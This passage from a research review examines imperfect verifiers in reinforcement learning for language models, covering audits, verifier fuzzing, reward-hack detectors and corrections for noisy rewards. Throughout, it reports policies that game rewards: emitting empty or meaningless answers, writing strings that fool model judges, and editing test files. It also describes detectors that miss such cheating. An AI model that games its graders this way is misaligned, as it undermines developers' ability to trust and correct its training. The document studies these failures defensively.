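Training therefore starts from identical records in both worlds. At each step, both runs choose the same prompt and sample the same response. The verifier gives the same verdict in both, because its output depends on the response and not on which answers are correct. Both runs then make the same update, so their records remain identical after that step and, by induction, after every later step.

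The record is the same in both worlds, so a monitor that reads only the record must raise an alarm in both or in neither, and it is wrong in one of them. Gradients, probabilities and further queries to the same verifier are also the same in both worlds, so they don't help. Even when some accepted responses are known to be wrong, the monitor can't reliably identify which ones. For any accepted response, there is a possible world in which the monitor misclassifies it at least half the time.

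Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a right response. Allowing false negatives would only add possible worlds, so the limit would still hold. Their more important assumption is that the monitor's only information about correctness is the verifier's verdicts. A monitor that can check arithmetic could exclude the possible worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5 is a right answer. When the policy trained by Zhao and colleagues began to write stock phrases with no answer, anyone who read the responses could have seen the problem. But the proof does mean that neither a rising reward nor a small drift from the reference model can establish that training is going well.

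The outside information can be a trusted label for a single response, which Moya and colleagues call an audit. Each audit excludes every world that is inconsistent with it. A stronger test suite, or a rule such as "an empty response is never right", excludes many worlds at once.

### Auditing a sample of verdicts

Before training, a developer can sample responses from the starting policy, run the verifier on them, and have people label some of them. Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen acceptances and find 190 right. The estimated precision is 95%. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion p from n cases, the Wilson interval, is

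(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.95, n = 200 and z = 1.96, this gives (0.960 ± 0.032) / 1.019, or 91.0% to 97.3%. So about 3% to 9% of rewards could be going to wrong solutions. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many labels.

Even if all 200 audited acceptances are correct, as many as 1.5% of all acceptances could still be wrong. A trigger present in 0.16% of acceptances would appear in only 27% of samples of this size, and in Prime Intellect's experiment a rewarded word that started at that frequency spread to nearly half of all responses. The 200 responses should also come from different prompts. With the within-group correlation that Xin estimated, 25 groups of eight responses to the same prompt would give only about as much information as 42 responses from separate prompts.

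An audit of acceptances says nothing about the right solutions that the verifier rejected. Suppose the verifier accepted 2,000 of 10,000 rollouts, and people also check 200 of the 8,000 rejections and find 10 right. The estimated totals are:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,900 | 400 |
| Wrong | 100 | 7,600 |

The false-negative rate is 400 of 2,300, or 17%, and the false-positive rate is 100 of 7,700, or 1.3%. Neither rate can be calculated from the accepted column alone. The false-negative rate is much less certain than the precision. Of the 200 rejections checked, 10 were right, which gives an interval of 2.7% to 9.0% for the share of rejected answers that are right. Even if the precision is exactly 95%, the false-negative rate could therefore be from 10% to 27%.

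An auditor can learn more from the same number of labels by checking suspicious responses more often, such as those on which two verifiers disagree. The auditor then has to weight each label by one divided by the response's chance of selection. Moya and colleagues describe this weighting for audits during training, and warn that very small chances produce large weights and noisy estimates. Auditors can measure some errors without human labels, as Xin does with equivalent rewrites of reference answers and Zhang does by comparing weak and strong test suites.

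A verifier's accuracy on a fixed sample only roughly predicts the result of training. Gupta and Joshi report that, in experiments by Yan and colleagues, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. They also cite a model for scoring individual reasoning steps that had resisted deliberate attacks but was still hacked when a policy trained against it.

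### Fuzzing the verifier

A random sample mostly contains responses the policy already writes often. Fuzzing, a software testing method, looks for rarer failures by feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers for arithmetic, short Python functions and tool calls (structured requests to another program, such as one that sends email).

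The method starts from a few tasks with known answers. A generator produces responses to them following fixed rules and labels each response right or wrong. In arithmetic, for example, it gives two contradictory answers, leaves out the marker for the final answer, or writes the right answer as an equivalent fraction. In code, it writes programs that pass only the visible tests, or that print the expected result without returning it.

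A permissive verifier and a stricter one then judge every response, and the program saves both verdicts. Ray calls a response an exploit candidate if the permissive verifier accepts it and the strict one rejects it. Such a response may still be correct, since the strict verifier can reject a right answer in an unusual form. Comparing the verdicts with the label shows which verifier is wrong and also exposes mistakes that both make. The last step is to add checks to the permissive verifier one at a time and see which errors each check removes.

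| Task | Most permissive rule | Wrong responses accepted | Check that removed the most | With all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Accept if the first number matches | 83% | Require a marked final answer (83% to 23%) | 0% |
| Tool calls | Check only that the required fields exist | 87% | Check the values in the fields (75% to 37%) | 0% |
| Code | Accept the expected text if the program prints it | 55% | Check what the function returns (55% to 26%) | 0% |

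Ray planted the bugs, chose responses that would trigger them, and wrote the strict versions to remove them, so these results aren't estimates of how often real verifiers fail. The size of each reduction also depends on how many responses of each kind the generator produced and on the order of the checks.

The test of existing software is more informative. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 responses labelled wrong and all 40 labelled right. Those ten responses mentioned the right value in a sentence without marking it as the final answer, so whether they are wrong depends on the format the developer requires. A stricter checker built on SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, accepted none of the 60 labelled wrong and all 40 labelled right. Its acceptance rate was lower only because it rejected those ten responses, so these cases don't support Ray's view that the lower rate is a drawback of strictness.

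A third program, which checks the structure of tool calls, rejected all 80 wrong cases, but it couldn't parse any of them, so the result doesn't show that it can detect a bad tool call. Reports of a false-positive rate should therefore include the share of responses the verifier could parse.

The planted errors were easy to find. A random search using only the permissive verifier's rewards found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials. A simple learner that chose among fixed response templates reached an average reward of 0.97 in arithmetic, while the strict verifier accepted only 17% of its responses. No language model was trained in these experiments, and a real policy may find verifier errors that no template covers.

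Model judges need different tests because their failures don't follow from a written rule. Gupta and Joshi report that *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searched judges' own likely outputs for short strings that would make the judges accept a wrong answer. It found strings that pushed the false-positive rate above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That is an upper bound, and more realistic additions to a response raised the rate to between 27.5% and 58% for judges based on Llama and to at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

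### Measuring errors while the policy trains

A verifier can pass all these tests and still fail later, because the policy's responses change. Gupta and Joshi cite two failures that a short trial run would have missed: one policy's reward from a fine-tuned judge diverged from its true reward near step 450, and another policy began to exploit a logic checker at about step 250.

The basic safeguard is to draw a random sample of current rollouts at regular intervals, including rejected ones, and score them with a more trusted judge. This gives an estimate of the oracle reward to plot beside the verifier's reward, and fresh estimates of both error rates. The two rewards alone can mislead, because

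average verifier reward − average oracle reward = share wrongly accepted − share wrongly rejected

If the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of rollouts and wrongly rejects another 10%, the curves coincide even though a fifth of the verdicts are wrong.

Small gaps are also hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose an audit of 200 rollouts finds 12 wrongly accepted and 4 wrongly rejected. The verifier's average reward is then 4 percentage points too high, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 8 points. A developer can combine several audits, or look for a steady rise in the gap, before concluding that the policy has begun to exploit an error. But the audits have to be frequent. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, so an audit every 100 steps could have missed the whole rise.

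The trusted judge can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning models learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used as the oracle. One policy won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark. If the oracle is a model, people should therefore keep checking some of its verdicts on the latest responses.

### Automatic detectors of reward hacking

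A detector checks a response or an agent's record of actions for signs of cheating. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a test set for detectors. It contains 517 coding sessions, 268 with a hack and 249 without, and covers 54 kinds of hack. Claude, instructed to make the hacks subtle, wrote the sessions, and three software engineers reviewed them.

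The best detector, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it compared several sessions. The paper also describes the second result as detecting 63% of the hacks, but macro F1 combines precision and recall for each class and averages the two classes, so it doesn't measure the share of hacks detected. Guessing by coin toss would score about 50% on a set with this class balance, so the detector was probably no better than chance on single sessions.

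Comparing a session with others helped most when the others were mostly honest. GRPO's groups of rollouts suit this kind of comparison, but a policy that has learned to hack may produce few honest rollouts to compare with. Detectors also did much worse on hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than on hacks visible in the form of the code, while people detected both kinds well.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) report better detection. They gave coding agents problems with an easy opportunity to cheat, such as editing the test files, and found that a model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. The most likely reason for the difference is that editing a test file leaves an obvious trace, while the hacks in TRACE were designed to be hard to notice. GPT-5.2 is also no longer a leading model, so current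 detectors may do better.

A cheating detector can miss verifier errors. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were genuine attempts that passed because the tests were weak, so they contained no cheating to detect.

### Why extra judges add little

Using several judges improves an audit's reliability much less if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula for clustered samples, the nine judges are worth only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, three judges would be worth 1.7 votes, and no number of judges could be worth more than 1 / 0.391 =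 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel whose judges erred independently. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel. Standard methods, such as weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

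Some of these shared errors may come from disputable labels. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on, and counted a judge as wrong whenever it differed from the human majority. Judges checking a mathematical answer against a reference might share fewer errors. But a separate test, in which judges chose the better of two responses, also gave a value of 2.0. Agreement among models therefore shouldn't replace a check against human labels. A different kind of evidence, such as running the code, is likely to add more than another model.

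### Certificates from a finite sample

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, propose a way to turn an audit into a statistical guarantee. Their method, RC-VAPO, applies each proposed update, sends it to a second verifier, or skips it. An update is harmful if the true label would have pushed the model in the opposite direction. The developer fixes a set of candidate decision rules, records what each would do on a calibration sample, and only then reveals the true labels. If a rule passes, then at a chosen confidence level, no more than a chosen share of the updates it applies are harmful.

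The guarantee covers only the stage of training that the sample represents. A change in the policy's rollouts or in the verifier requires a new certificate with new labels. The guarantee also limits only the share of harmful updates and doesn't ensure that the final model will be more accurate.

A certificate is empty when no rule passes, in which case the method skips every update. Let C be the share of updates that a rule applies, R the observed harmful share of those, and ρ the target. With n labelled records, G candidate rules and an allowed failure probability δ, a rule passes if

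C(ρ − R) ≥ √(ln(3G/δ) / 2n)

The table shows the number of records this requires for a single candidate rule that applies 41% of updates, with 95% confidence.

| Target | Observed harmful share | Labelled records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7.0% | About 113,000 |
| 8% | 0% | About 1,900 |
| 30% | 7.0% | About 230 |

The first row uses the paper's main result, but the paper lists only 512 calibration questions. If each question supplied one record, a rule that applied 41% of updates would fail at the 8% target even if none of those updates were harmful. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that 58 of 60 runs met that target and 54 of 60 met a stricter 6% target. A sample of 512 would be enough for a 30% target, but almost a third of the applied updates could then be harmful.

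Part of the problem is that the bound ignores how rare harmful updates are. For one fixed rule and independent records, a normal approximation would require roughly 4,000 records for the first row. Collecting that many is practical for one certificate but burdensome if the developer has to renew it whenever the policy changes.

### What studies should report

Gupta and Joshi found the results of different studies hard to compare, because few describe their verifiers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. They propose a reporting protocol, whose main items are:

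| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Version and settings, the share of responses it can read, and, separately, the grader used for the final evaluation |
| Verifier errors | False-positive and false-negative rates (or J, with its margin of error), measured on responses the policy itself wrote, once when training starts and again when it ends; adversarial tests of any model judge |
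| Training | Oracle reward beside training reward; final and best checkpoints; pass@k as well as pass@1; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparisons with random rewards and format-only rewards; test sets newer than the model |
| Rewards without a reference answer | How often the reward is right, as well as how often the label is |
| Data | Audited reference answers, and published verdicts and code |

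Labels and rewards can differ in accuracy when the policy's most common answer serves as the answer key. In one study, only 37% of these labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label and so correctly earned no reward.

Following the protocol requires measuring error rates only at the start and end of training. Those measurements can show that a verifier got worse but not when, which a developer would need to know to choose an earlier checkpoint. The protocol also sets no sample size, so a study could comply with it even if its audit were too small to detect a serious problem.

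The survey also shows that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results came from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks, but no training studies.

The reliance on Qwen matters because model families respond differently to verifier errors, as the experiments with random rewards showed. Qwen may also be quicker to exploit a loophole. Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and then applied reinforcement learning. Only two models began to hack within 100 steps, and both were Qwen models. A tolerable error rate measured on Qwen may therefore be too high or too low for another model.

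## How to build a more reliable verifier

Rule-based answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so one way to improve them is to have a language model recheck the answers they reject. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried this with several models in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, first on a fixed set of responses and then to provide the reward in training. Fine-tuning improved one model's results on the fixed set, but using that model for the reward ruined the training run.

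### Letting a model review the rejections

Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets that developers use for RLVR. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people who checked a sample. On solutions from the strongest model, three popular rule checkers had a precision of about 99% or more. Their recall was lowest on Skywork-OR1, a newer and harder dataset, where it ranged from 78%, for a checker that mostly compares strings, to 88%, for Math-Verify. A typical false negative was an answer of 45° where the reference was π/4.

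In the hybrid design that Huang and colleagues propose, the rule checker judges every response and a model reviews only the rejected ones. The combined recall is

recall of hybrid = recall of rules + (1 − recall of rules) × recall of model on rejected answers

On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify accepted 93.5% of the right answers. A general-purpose DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters then reviewed the answers Math-Verify had rejected and accepted half of the right ones, which raised recall to 0.935 + 0.065 × 0.50 = 96.8%. Used alone, the same model accepted only 77.4% of the right answers, partly because small models tend to overthink easy comparisons.

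Like TinyV, the reviewer can add false positives but not remove them. Using it raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 0.5% to 1.4% on DeepScaleR and from 1.2% to 4.6% on Skywork-OR1.

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with GRPO. The best checkpoint averaged 57.3% across six mathematics test sets with the hybrid verifier and 55.0% with Math-Verify alone. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer. They report that the score gap did not shrink as training went on, and conclude that more computing power can't replace a better verifier.

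The real gain may be smaller than 2.3 points, because a rule checker also graded the test answers. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, graded them with GPT-4o as well, and the hybrid led by 60.4% to 58.4%. Much of that lead came from a short AMC test with one attempt per problem, where the hybrid was 7.5 points ahead. When the later version averaged 32 attempts, the AMC difference fell to 1.8 points. Using those scores instead would reduce the GPT-4o lead to about 1 point, which could easily be chance in a comparison of single runs.

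### A better classifier that made training worse

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the reviewer on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o. Its precision and recall on rejected answers both rose. But after about 450 training steps, the policy began to answer with a single symbol or a long run of meaningless characters, and the fine-tuned reviewer accepted these answers. The training reward rose sharply while accuracy collapsed. The same happened after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 steps on a general science dataset.

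The table compares five verifiers for the DeepScaleR runs. The column on trick answers shows how often, on average, each verifier accepted an empty or manipulative answer when Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds on 471 problems.

| Reviewer of rejected answers | Precision / recall on those answers | Trick answers accepted | Average score after training | AIME 2024 | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
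| None (Math-Verify alone) | – | – | 55.0% | 15.3% | No |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, general-purpose | 68% / 49% | 12.3% | 57.3% | 20.4% | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 73% / 62% | 18.8% | 55.6% | 17.8% | Yes |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 90% / 86% | 7.7% | 57.0% | 18.4% | No |
| xVerify, 3B | 90% / 78% | 0.4% | Not reported | 21.7% | No |

As with the judge that accepted empty responses, accuracy on the fixed set didn't reveal the problem because the set contained only genuine attempts. During training, the policy can exploit the verifier by finding just one response that earns more reward than a genuine attempt on some prompts. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts a certain symbol 30% of the time. Outputting the symbol then earns three times as much reward, on average, as trying to solve the problem.

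Testing with trick answers is more informative but still doesn't settle whether a verifier is safe. The general-purpose DeepSeek model accepted meaningless text about twice as often as its fine-tuned version (20.8% against 10.6%), yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the loophole. The policy may also have missed it by chance, since training can't reinforce a trick until the policy has produced it. One run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that the same verifier would be safe with a stronger policy or a longer run.

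xVerify differs from the other reviewers in the table because it gives its verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues call such a verifier discriminative. In their run with xVerify, the training reward stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the reward from GPT-4o's verdicts for 550 steps. They argue that a written chain of reasoning gives a response more opportunity to mislead the verifier. This is plausible, and Zhao and colleagues likewise found that asking a judge to reason first could sharply increase false positives. But xVerify also had different training data and twice as many parameters as the verifier that failed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The policy didn't exploit general-verifier either, and that model does write out its reasoning.

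### What purpose-trained verifiers add

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained verifiers on about 43,000 labelled responses. GPT-4o labelled all the original responses twice, and people checked the difficult mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels differed. To teach the verifiers to recognise an answer in different forms, the paper rewrote mathematical answers in equivalent notation and varied the sentences that state the final answer using more than 1,000 patterns. The verifiers exceeded 95% accuracy, even on a test set built from datasets not used in training.

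That figure includes many answers that a rule checker would also judge correctly. On the harder cases that Math-Verify had rejected, the 3-billion-parameter xVerify recognized only 78% of the right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward improved on Math-Verify by just 0.8 points, even though xVerify was far more accurate as a classifier.

Similarly, general-verifier was the best classifier of rejected answers in Huang and colleagues' comparison, but the model trained with it scored 0.3 points lower than the one trained with the general-purpose DeepSeek reviewer. Compared with rules alone, it added 2.0 points on DeepScaleR, 1.9 on Skywork-OR1 and 3.6 on the general science dataset.

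The gains were modest partly because Math-Verify already accepted 93.5% of right answers on DeepScaleR, which left little to correct. On the science dataset it accepted only 47% of them, and the gain was larger, though not in proportion to the number of false negatives. The 3.6-point gain was measured on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, so it amounts to about seven questions.

Less evidence is available on CompassVerifier, another verifier trained for both evaluation and rewards. Gupta and Joshi group it with xVerify, TinyV and the hybrid as remedies that bring small gains in training and whose own false positives often go unreported. They also cite a finding from its development that most responses that verifiers disagreed on were wrong. This suggests that model judges accept too many wrong answers. The model in a hybrid reviews only rejected answers, most of which are also wrong,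 so even a low false-positive rate can lead it to reward many wrong answers.

### Generating tests and testing them

A code verifier becomes more reliable when its tests cover more of the inputs that expose mistakes. If a wrong program fails on 5% of possible inputs, three random tests would catch it 14% of the time, and 100 would catch it 99.4% of the time.

Writing that many tests by hand is slow, so developers automate it. A program or language model generates inputs, and a trusted solution computes the expected outputs. Adversarial generation is more targeted because it starts from a wrong program that passed the existing tests. It searches for an input on which that program and the trusted solution give different outputs, then adds that input to the suite.

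However, generated tests can reject correct programs. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a non-empty list, and a generated test uses an empty list. The trusted solution might return 0, while an equally good program might report an error and fail the test. Adding tests makes such rejections more likely. If each of 100 tests had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a correct program, the suite would reject about 63% of correct programs. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) add in *Aletheia* that the correct output is hard to specify for open-ended tasks.

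A developer can reduce these errors by checking the tests against programs whose correctness is already known. Venkatkrishna and colleagues started from programming-contest problems with about 25 generated tests each. They kept a problem only if its tests accepted more than 90% of the correct submissions and rejected more than 90% of the incorrect ones. Most software projects lack the large stocks of judged submissions that contest websites have.

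Running each proposed test before adding it also helps. Rajan found that most of the model-written tests in one audit were faulty. Gupta and Joshi report, however, that a repair loop in the same study ran its tests in an isolated environment and fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. They also cite a benchmark of tool-using agents, where securing the graders reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success at the tasks.

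There is little evidence that better tests produce better models. In the closest experiment, Zhang replaced the original MBPP tests with a much larger generated suite, which hardly improved small models.

Another option is to train a model to judge programs without running them. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained verifiers with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five. Reasoning before the verdict helped the smallest models little but was essential at 14 billion parameters. Direct verdicts seemed safer in Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, but they could make a large code verifier less accurate. Venkatkrishna and colleagues didn't use their verifiers as rewards, partly because of the expense, so it isn't known whether the safety of direct verdicts or the accuracy gained from reasoning matters more in training.

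### Scoring the steps of a solution

A process verifier, usually called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution. It can give credit for sound steps in a failed attempt and penalise faulty steps that happen to lead to the right answer. Developers typically turn the step scores into a single reward by taking the lowest score, the last score or the product of all the scores.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems using only a process verifier's scores as the reward. With a Skywork verifier, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a Qwen verifier, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write only one introductory sentence. The Qwen verifier identifies the first wrong step, and the reward was the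 lowest step score. A response that makes no mathematical claim has no wrong step, so it earns full reward.

Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the Skywork verifier's reward came from style. They reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, and the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's average was 0.246, so the wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% isn't necessarily due to better reasoning, since accuracy remained so low. These experiments are a severe test, because such a small model could rarely earn reward by solving AIME problems correctly.

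*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) proposes using a process verifier only when the answer checker rejects every rollout in a group. If the checker accepts some rollouts and rejects others, training uses ordinary GRPO. In an all-rejected group, the method adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps in the same solution. To get each step's advantage, it subtracts the group's average sum and divides by the standard deviation of the group's sums, so different steps of one solution can have different advantages.

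Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with and without this restriction, which they call a gate. They also tried the gate with a simpler reward, the product of all the step scores. Averaging their results over six mathematics test sets gives:

| Process reward | Used on every prompt | Used only in all-rejected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Sum of current and later step scores | 21.7% | 27.8% |

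Ordinary GRPO with the answer checker alone scored 24.8%. Even the simple product worked well once the gate restricted its use, so most of the benefit came from the gate. The full method beat ordinary GRPO by 3.0 points, and by 1.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter policy. The abstract gives gains of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative improvements, and much of them comes from a few extra correct answers on short tests.

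Even with the gate, the process verifier is used in a large part of training. After one pass of ordinary GRPO over the MATH training set, the smaller policy still earned no reward on 40% of prompts. On a harder dataset the share was 78%, and the process verifier's scores matched correctness much less closely there, so the method relies on the process verifier most where it is least reliable. The method also leaves the answer checker's false positives in place, because a single wrongly accepted rollout turns off the process verifier for the whole group.

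Adding up later scores could favor longer solutions. Suppose one rejected solution has two steps and another has four, and every step scores 0.5. The sum for the first step is 1.0 in the short solution and 2.0 in the long one, which gives advantages of −0.16 and +1.72. Training would reinforce the longer solution's first step even though none of its steps scored higher. A policy might therefore learn to pad its solutions, although Agrawal and colleagues found far fewer highly scored wrong answers with their method than with the product of scores used on every prompt.

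### Training judges on known failures

When tests reveal responses that fool a judge, a developer can label those responses wrong and fine-tune the judge on them. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge, Master-RM, this way. It resisted their ten empty responses, but they didn't train a policy against it.

*AdvJudge-Zero* included such a test. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed with the original judge, mostly because the policy learned to write empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge on known failures reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so much of the improvement in the average came from preventing the collapses.

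Hardening protected the judges mainly against the failures they had trained on. A new search still found short additions that made the hardened judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers. Weaknesses also vary between models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs containing a good response and one designed to exploit the scorer. On average they preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs, but every model was weak on at least one kind of exploit, and one model did so in only 21% of one kind of pair. A developer who hardens a judge against one kind of failure therefore still has to test it on others.

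### Retraining the verifier as the policy improves

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) made retraining the verifier part of its method. One model was trained to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A second model, the verifier, lists each proof's faults and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps, or 0 if it has a fatal error. Mathematicians scored the first set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs.

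This reward also had a loophole. If the mathematicians gave a proof 0.5, the verifier could get full reward by giving the same score, even if the fault it described didn't exist. Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating, so describing a nonexistent fault could reduce the reward to zero.

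The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The checking model supplied both the training reward and these ratings, so some of the increase may come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that this model rates highly, even if they are no more truthful. Independent ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence that the criticisms improved.

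Shao and colleagues also used the checking model to label new proofs. For each proof, the verifier wrote several independent analyses, and the checking model examined every reported fault several times. If the checking model confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. Repeating the analysis makes the verifier more likely to find a subtle fault, and checking each reported fault limits the false reports that repetition would otherwise add.

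In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. Each round trained the verifier on proofs from the improved prover, which helps because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. However, if the verifier misses a fault every time, flawed proofs will be labelled correct in the new training data. This could reinforce the verifier's error unless people keep checking a sample.

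The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with mathematicians grading the proofs. It also used the same verification skills to search through and refine many candidate proofs for each problem. Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparable prover without the second check, so the result doesn't show how much that check contributed.

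## How to train when the verifier stays imperfect

Developers who can't improve their verifier any further can still change how the training algorithm uses the verifier's verdicts. The possible changes depend on whether they know the verifier's error rates, the true labels of some responses, or the signs of some kinds of cheating.

### Correcting for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, assume that the verifier makes random errors at fixed rates. A wrong solution then earns the false-positive rate (FPR) on average, and a right one earns FPR + J. Subtracting the FPR and dividing by J turns these averages into 0 and 1, the rewards a perfect verifier would give:

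corrected reward = (verifier's reward − FPR) / J

This is called the backward correction. With an FPR of 10% and a false-negative rate (FNR) of 20%, J is 0.7. An accepted solution gets a reward of 0.9 / 0.7 = +1.286, and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.143. The verifier accepts 80% of correct solutions, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. It accepts 10% of incorrect solutions, so their average reward is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

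The correction is right only on average, and single rewards become more erratic as J approaches zero.

| FPR / FNR | J | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Standard deviation for a right solution | Labels of each kind to estimate J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 0.7 | +1.29 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 1,800 |
| 30% / 40% | 0.3 | +2.33 | −1.00 | 1.63 | 9,700 |
| 40% / 50% | 0.1 | +6.00 | −4.00 | 5.00 | 88,000 |

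The last column comes from a bound by El Mansouri and colleagues, who developed the same correction independently of GRPO's usual scaling. With that many labelled correct solutions and the same number of labelled incorrect ones, the estimate of J will be within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence. When J is close to zero, a poor estimate can have the wrong sign, and the correction would then train the policy to produce incorrect solutions.

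### What the correction does in GRPO

The backward correction has no effect if a developer feeds the corrected rewards directly to GRPO, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation undoes it. If the verifier accepts 4 of 8 rollouts, the advantages are +1.00 and −1.00 with or without the correction.

El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect verifier's rewards would have had. They take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the verifier's errors should have added:

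Z = Var(r̂) − [r̄ · FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − r̄) · FPR(1 − FPR)] / J²

Here r̂ is the corrected reward and r̄ is its group average, which estimates the share of correct solutions. Dividing by √Z raises the advantages in the example from ±1.00 to ±1.27. If the verifier accepts only 1 rollout in 8, that rollout's advantage rises from +2.65 to +4.85. But with an FPR of 10%, eight wrong solutions would also produce about one acceptance. In small groups, the correction therefore gives the most weight to some of the least trustworthy verdicts.

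The correction is simpler in Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the group average still cancels the FPR, so the correction only divides by J, which makes every advantage larger by the same factor. For random errors, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average, so the correction only restores its size. The size matters mainly relative to the KL penalty, which holds the policy closer to its starting point when the reward signal is weak. Lowering the weight of the penalty might give much the same benefit without requiring labels.

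In experiments with planted random errors, the correction recovered part of the lost accuracy. At J = 0.3, it raised Qwen3-4B from 24.9% to 31.6% on MATH, still far below the 52.2% it reached with correct verdicts. At J = 0.7, Llama-3.2-1B scored higher on GSM8K with corrected rewards (71.0%) than with perfect ones (65.7%). El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. But the correction is meant to reproduce the average update from perfect rewards, so chance or a poorly chosen penalty weight could equally explain the difference.

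They also tried three existing reward models as verifiers, converting each model's scores to accept or reject decisions. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the data and changed half of its right answers to wrong ones.

| Policy and test set | Reward model's FPR / FNR | Algorithm | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 21.6% / 32.4% | GRPO | 76.5% | 79.1% |
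| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 2.0% / 39.2% | GRPO | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 21.6% / 32.4% | Dr. GRPO | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 2.0% / 39.2% | Dr. GRPO | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 21.6% / 32.4% | Dr. GRPO | 64.0% | 68.5% |
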